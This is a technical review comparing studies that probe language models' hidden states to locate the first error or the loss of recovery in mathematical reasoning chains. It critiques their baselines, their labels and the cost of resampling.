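Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to locate the first invalid step from how hidden states change between steps. They represented each step by a vector $h_t$, the average of the top-layer states over that step's tokens. They propose that this vector changes fairly smoothly during correct reasoning and jumps when an error occurs.

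Their first detector, which they call the teacher, begins by centring and rescaling each chain's vectors with the mean and spread of its correct steps. It then looks for directions in which first errors stand out. Let $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ be the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ those of the erroneous steps, with first errors counting four times as much as the steps after them. The teacher computes

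$$M = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top + C_1 - \alpha C_0$$

and keeps the 16 directions for which this matrix gives the highest values. This is called contrastive principal component analysis. A direction scores well if errors are far from correct steps along it or vary a lot along it, and badly if correct steps already vary a lot.

Let $z_t$ be the position of step $t$ in this smaller space. The teacher calculates the velocity and the acceleration from neighbouring steps:

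$$v_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|, \qquad a_t = \|z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}\|$$

If a chain moves through the positions 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 along one direction, its velocities are 1, 1, 4 and 1. The acceleration has a magnitude of 3 both at the fourth step, where the chain jumps, and at the fifth, where it returns to normal speed. A small network scores each step using these numbers, the position, its distance from the centre, the sharpness of the turn and a running average of the movement. The detector marks the error at the first step whose score crosses a threshold.

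The second detector, the student, is a recurrent network that reads the whole series of unprocessed step vectors in both directions. It learns from the step labels and the teacher's scores. The table gives the results on ProcessBench.

| Detector | AUROC for single steps | First error found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 68.7 |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24.4 |
| Attention scores | 0.619 | 43.8 |
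| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46.3 |

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token and needs no probe. It was close to chance at classifying steps but found the first error more often than the student did. A good AUROC may not help find the first error, partly because the detector must not flag any step before it. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps gets through ten correct steps without a false alarm only about 60% of the time.

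A detector can also raise its AUROC by tracking how far along the chain a step is. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as incorrect, so within any chain that contains an error, step number alone ranks all the incorrect steps above all the correct ones. They report no baseline that uses only position or length. If the other column also counts solutions without errors, a detector that never flagged an error would score about 35% on the full benchmark, as the student did.

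### What the teacher learns from the labels

The teacher did much better, but it can't be used on a new chain because centring the vectors requires a list of that chain's correct steps, at test time as well as in training. Since every step from the first error onwards counts as incorrect, this list already identifies the first error. If the list contains steps 1 to 3, the first error is step 4.

Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that the teacher is not usable in practice and treat its score as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. But the labels could produce a good score even if there were no signal. Suppose that the step vectors are pure noise with variance $s^2$ in every dimension and that the first $n$ steps are correct. After centring on the mean of those $n$ steps, the average squared distance from the centre, per dimension, is

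$$s^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) \text{ for a correct step,} \qquad s^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big) \text{ for any other step.}$$

The correct steps are closer to the centre because the centre is computed from them. With two correct steps, the other steps are on average three times as far away in squared distance. With only one, that step is the centre. Many errors in ProcessBench come after only a few correct steps, so this effect could be large. Running the teacher on random vectors would show how much of the 68.7% this effect explains.

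One result suggests that the labels are not the whole explanation. In the projected space, 83.9% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of the steps after an error. The centring leaves out both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The extra weight the projection gives to first errors might explain it, if the plotted steps include those used to fit the projection.

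The transfer results can also be interpreted in two ways. Alvarez and Baheri trained each detector on the states of one model, from the Qwen, Llama or Mistral family, and tested it on all three models.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, first error found (%) | 77.5–78.3 | 74.4–75.7 |
| Another model, first error found (%) | 72.2–75.9, and 77.8 in one case | 27.0–35.4 |
| Another model, AUROC | 0.90–0.92 | 0.33–0.59 |

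They conclude that the teacher captures something intrinsic to reasoning errors, while the student learns the quirks of one model. But the student's collapse was to be expected, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction for the same thing, and so no reason to expect a detector that reads one model's raw states to work on the other's. The teacher's stability would also be expected if much of its information came from the labels, which are the same whichever model reads the text.

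The student found 92.9% of first errors on PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues point out that the complete solutions in one of PRM800K's two test sets all stop at the earliest error, so a detector that sees the whole chain can find the error by picking the last step. If Alvarez and Baheri's data include many solutions like this, the score is weak evidence that the student can recognize errors. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the student on the other three datasets and tested it on PRM800K, it found 9.7% of first errors.

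Detectors that read only the text are a strong baseline for this task. On GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, Wang and colleagues' method found the first error in 68% to 81% of the faulty solutions, depending on which language model did the checking. In Zheng and colleagues' original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 across all four parts on a score that combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

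### Detecting failure and telling its types apart

Subhnil and colleagues first asked how well hidden states predict a wrong final answer. They merged paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens, took one state per step from layers 23 and 24, and trained a small transformer on these states to predict whether the chain would succeed. They compared it with a classifier that used only eleven text features, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, where it states its final answer, and how long its sentences are.

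The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 for the text features on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contribute some information that these features miss. The features ignore the mathematics, and a classifier that could follow the argument might close the rest of the gap.

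The next table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure, meaning that it gave a wrong chain at least a 50% chance of being right at its final step.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model (%) | Missed, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Recovery lost partway | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Near miss | 49.0 | 46.6 |

These rates are high partly because of the cutoff. Only 17% of the 8B model's chains were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. The 8B probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to fail to flag chains that had lost recovery than near misses, even after controlling for difficulty, chain length, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start. For the 4B model, the difference was 3.7 points.

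A possible explanation is that a near miss ends with the model still undecided, while a model that lost the ability to recover much earlier has settled on its wrong answer. A probe for correctness may partly detect that the model has settled. But the ordering depends on the probe. A second probe, trained to predict the estimated continuation values of incorrect chains, ranked the two types in the opposite order. It also differed in its attention pattern and training schedule, so the researchers don't attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

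### A rule that knows only the length

To test localisation, Subhnil and colleagues trained a "pointer" probe on the 4B model. The probe reads the states of all the steps in a finished chain and picks the step where the model lost the ability to recover. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the labelled step.

The competitor is a rule that sees nothing but the number of steps, $L$. With steps numbered from 0, it always predicts

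$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a single fraction fitted on other problems. With $f = 0.75$, it would pick step 15 in every chain of 21 steps.

| Probe | Model | Found by the probe (%) | Found by the length rule (%) | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4B | 46.3 | 46.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer, tested on a second set of labels | 4B | 42.9 | 44.6 | 0 of 5 |
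| Continuation values, tested on the second set | 4B | 36.4 | 48.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Continuation values | 8B | 42.9 | 50.3 | 0 of 5 |

No single probe beat the length rule. Without that rule for comparison, a score of 46% would have looked respectable, so the missing baseline in Alvarez and Baheri's study matters.

The pointer probe seems to use some information beyond length. It disagreed with the length rule on about a third of the chains, and on those chains the two were right about equally often. Under one of two training set-ups, averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. Under the other, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been chance.

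Part of the difficulty is that, by definition, whether the model has lost recovery at a given step depends on what it writes afterward. A second chain with the same first three steps as the worked sequence but no later success would have its loss at step 3 instead of step 5. The two chains would have identical hidden states up to step 3, so no probe that reads only those states could get both right. This doesn't explain the pointer probe's errors, because that probe reads the finished chain.

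The labels are a more serious problem. Subhnil and colleagues estimated continuation values at only some of the steps, mostly every second one, with between 4 and 16 continuations each. If the true value at a step is 0.2, four independent continuations all fail 41% of the time and eight all fail 17% of the time. For 815 of the chains that lost recovery, the researchers repeated the labelling with different numbers of continuations, and in 84 of them the second labelling gave a different type of failure. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector could score against such labels. The researchers suspect that this noise, rather than a lack of information in the states, is the main reason the probes failed.

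They also discovered that they had read the states too early. An error in handling padded text shifted each reading to as many as 512 tokens before the step's last token. For about half of the chains, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. In the pen chain, this would be like looking for the 14 in a state that the model computed before writing it. Since a step has at least 400 tokens, the shift is usually about one step, and the scoring tolerates two. The error probably weakened the signal without eliminating it, but the researchers did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. Their result therefore applies only to these probes and stored states, and they say that a better probe might succeed.

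### What resampling costs

The alternative to a probe is to sample continuations and see where they stop succeeding. Subhnil and colleagues simulated such a search with their stored estimates. The search checked an average of 6.6 points per chain and came within two steps of the label in 80.4% of cases. This can't be compared with the pointer probe's 46%, because the search used the same estimates that had produced the labels. The simulation shows that a search can skip many of the steps, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

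With 4 to 8 continuations at each point, the search needs roughly 26 to 53 per chain, each of up to 4,096 tokens. A probe needs only the hidden states, which the model computes anyway. Resampling also requires the correct answer for grading the continuations, so it can label training data but can't locate the error in a problem that nobody has solved.

Testing every step takes more computation. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, 8 for each step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that labeling nearly a million steps this way took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 83 seconds of processor time per step.

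*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search, which tests the middle of the chain and continues in the half that contains the error. But this assumes that a model never recovers after a point with no successes. In the worked sequence, the search would test step 2, find successes, test step 3, find none, and stop without testing step 4, which has two successes.

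Resampling is also an unreliable way to find the first invalid step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with using a language model to judge the steps of the same 860,000 solutions. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the data. The researchers then trained verifiers on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives the percentage of faulty solutions in which each verifier found the first error. The last column is the average over the benchmark's four parts, weighted by the number of faulty solutions in each.

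| Source of the training labels | Solutions used | GSM8K (%) | Omni-MATH (%) | All four parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 53.1 | 29.8 | 39 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 44.0 | 22.3 | 28 |
| Resampling | 860,000 | 62.3 | 12.1 | 23 |

Labels from resampling worked best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding, since a model that can solve a problem from any valid step will usually fail only after a real error. On hard problems, more of its failures come from its own limits.

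These verifiers are also evidence about end-of-step states. Each one is a language model with a small network on top that reads the state at the last token of every step. When the verifiers were trained on human labels, that state indicated the first error in 39% of the faulty solutions. But this training changed the whole language model, so the original model's states may not have contained this information in a readable form.

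### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Alvarez and Baheri report that the first error can be detected in the hidden states, but Subhnil and colleagues report that they could not locate the failing step any better than a rule based on length did. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Alvarez and Baheri | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | first invalid step | loss of recovery |
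| Source of the labels | mostly human judgement | sampled continuations |
| Steps | usually a line or paragraph | at least 400 tokens |
| State for each step | average over its tokens | one token, often read too early |
| Counts as found | the exact step | within two steps |
| Trained detector that needs no test labels | 34.4% (ProcessBench) | 46.3% (4B model) |
| Simple competitor | 46.3% (token entropy) | 46.9% (length rule) |

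A detector could be perfect at one task and fail at the other. In the pen chain, the correct answer is step 1 in Alvarez and Baheri's task and step 3 in the task used by Subhnil and colleagues. The solutions in ProcessBench also come from many different models, so the model whose states Alvarez and Baheri read had often not written the text. An error in the text therefore doesn't show whether that model could have recovered.

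The conflict is even smaller if we consider only the student, the detector that could work on a new chain. On ProcessBench, the student found fewer errors than token entropy did. Subhnil and colleagues found something similar, though they used a different target and compared against a different method. The student scored better on other data, but those scores were reported without a position baseline.

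A fairer comparison would put both labels on the same chains. Experts could mark the first invalid step in a few hundred Qwen3 chains, and researchers could sample at least 50 continuations from every step to estimate whether the model can still recover. They could then train the same probe on each label, using hidden states from the true end of the step. The length rule and a text-only verifier should serve as baselines for both. If the probe beat these baselines only on the experts' labels, the hidden states would reflect that a step is invalid but not whether the model can still recover from it.
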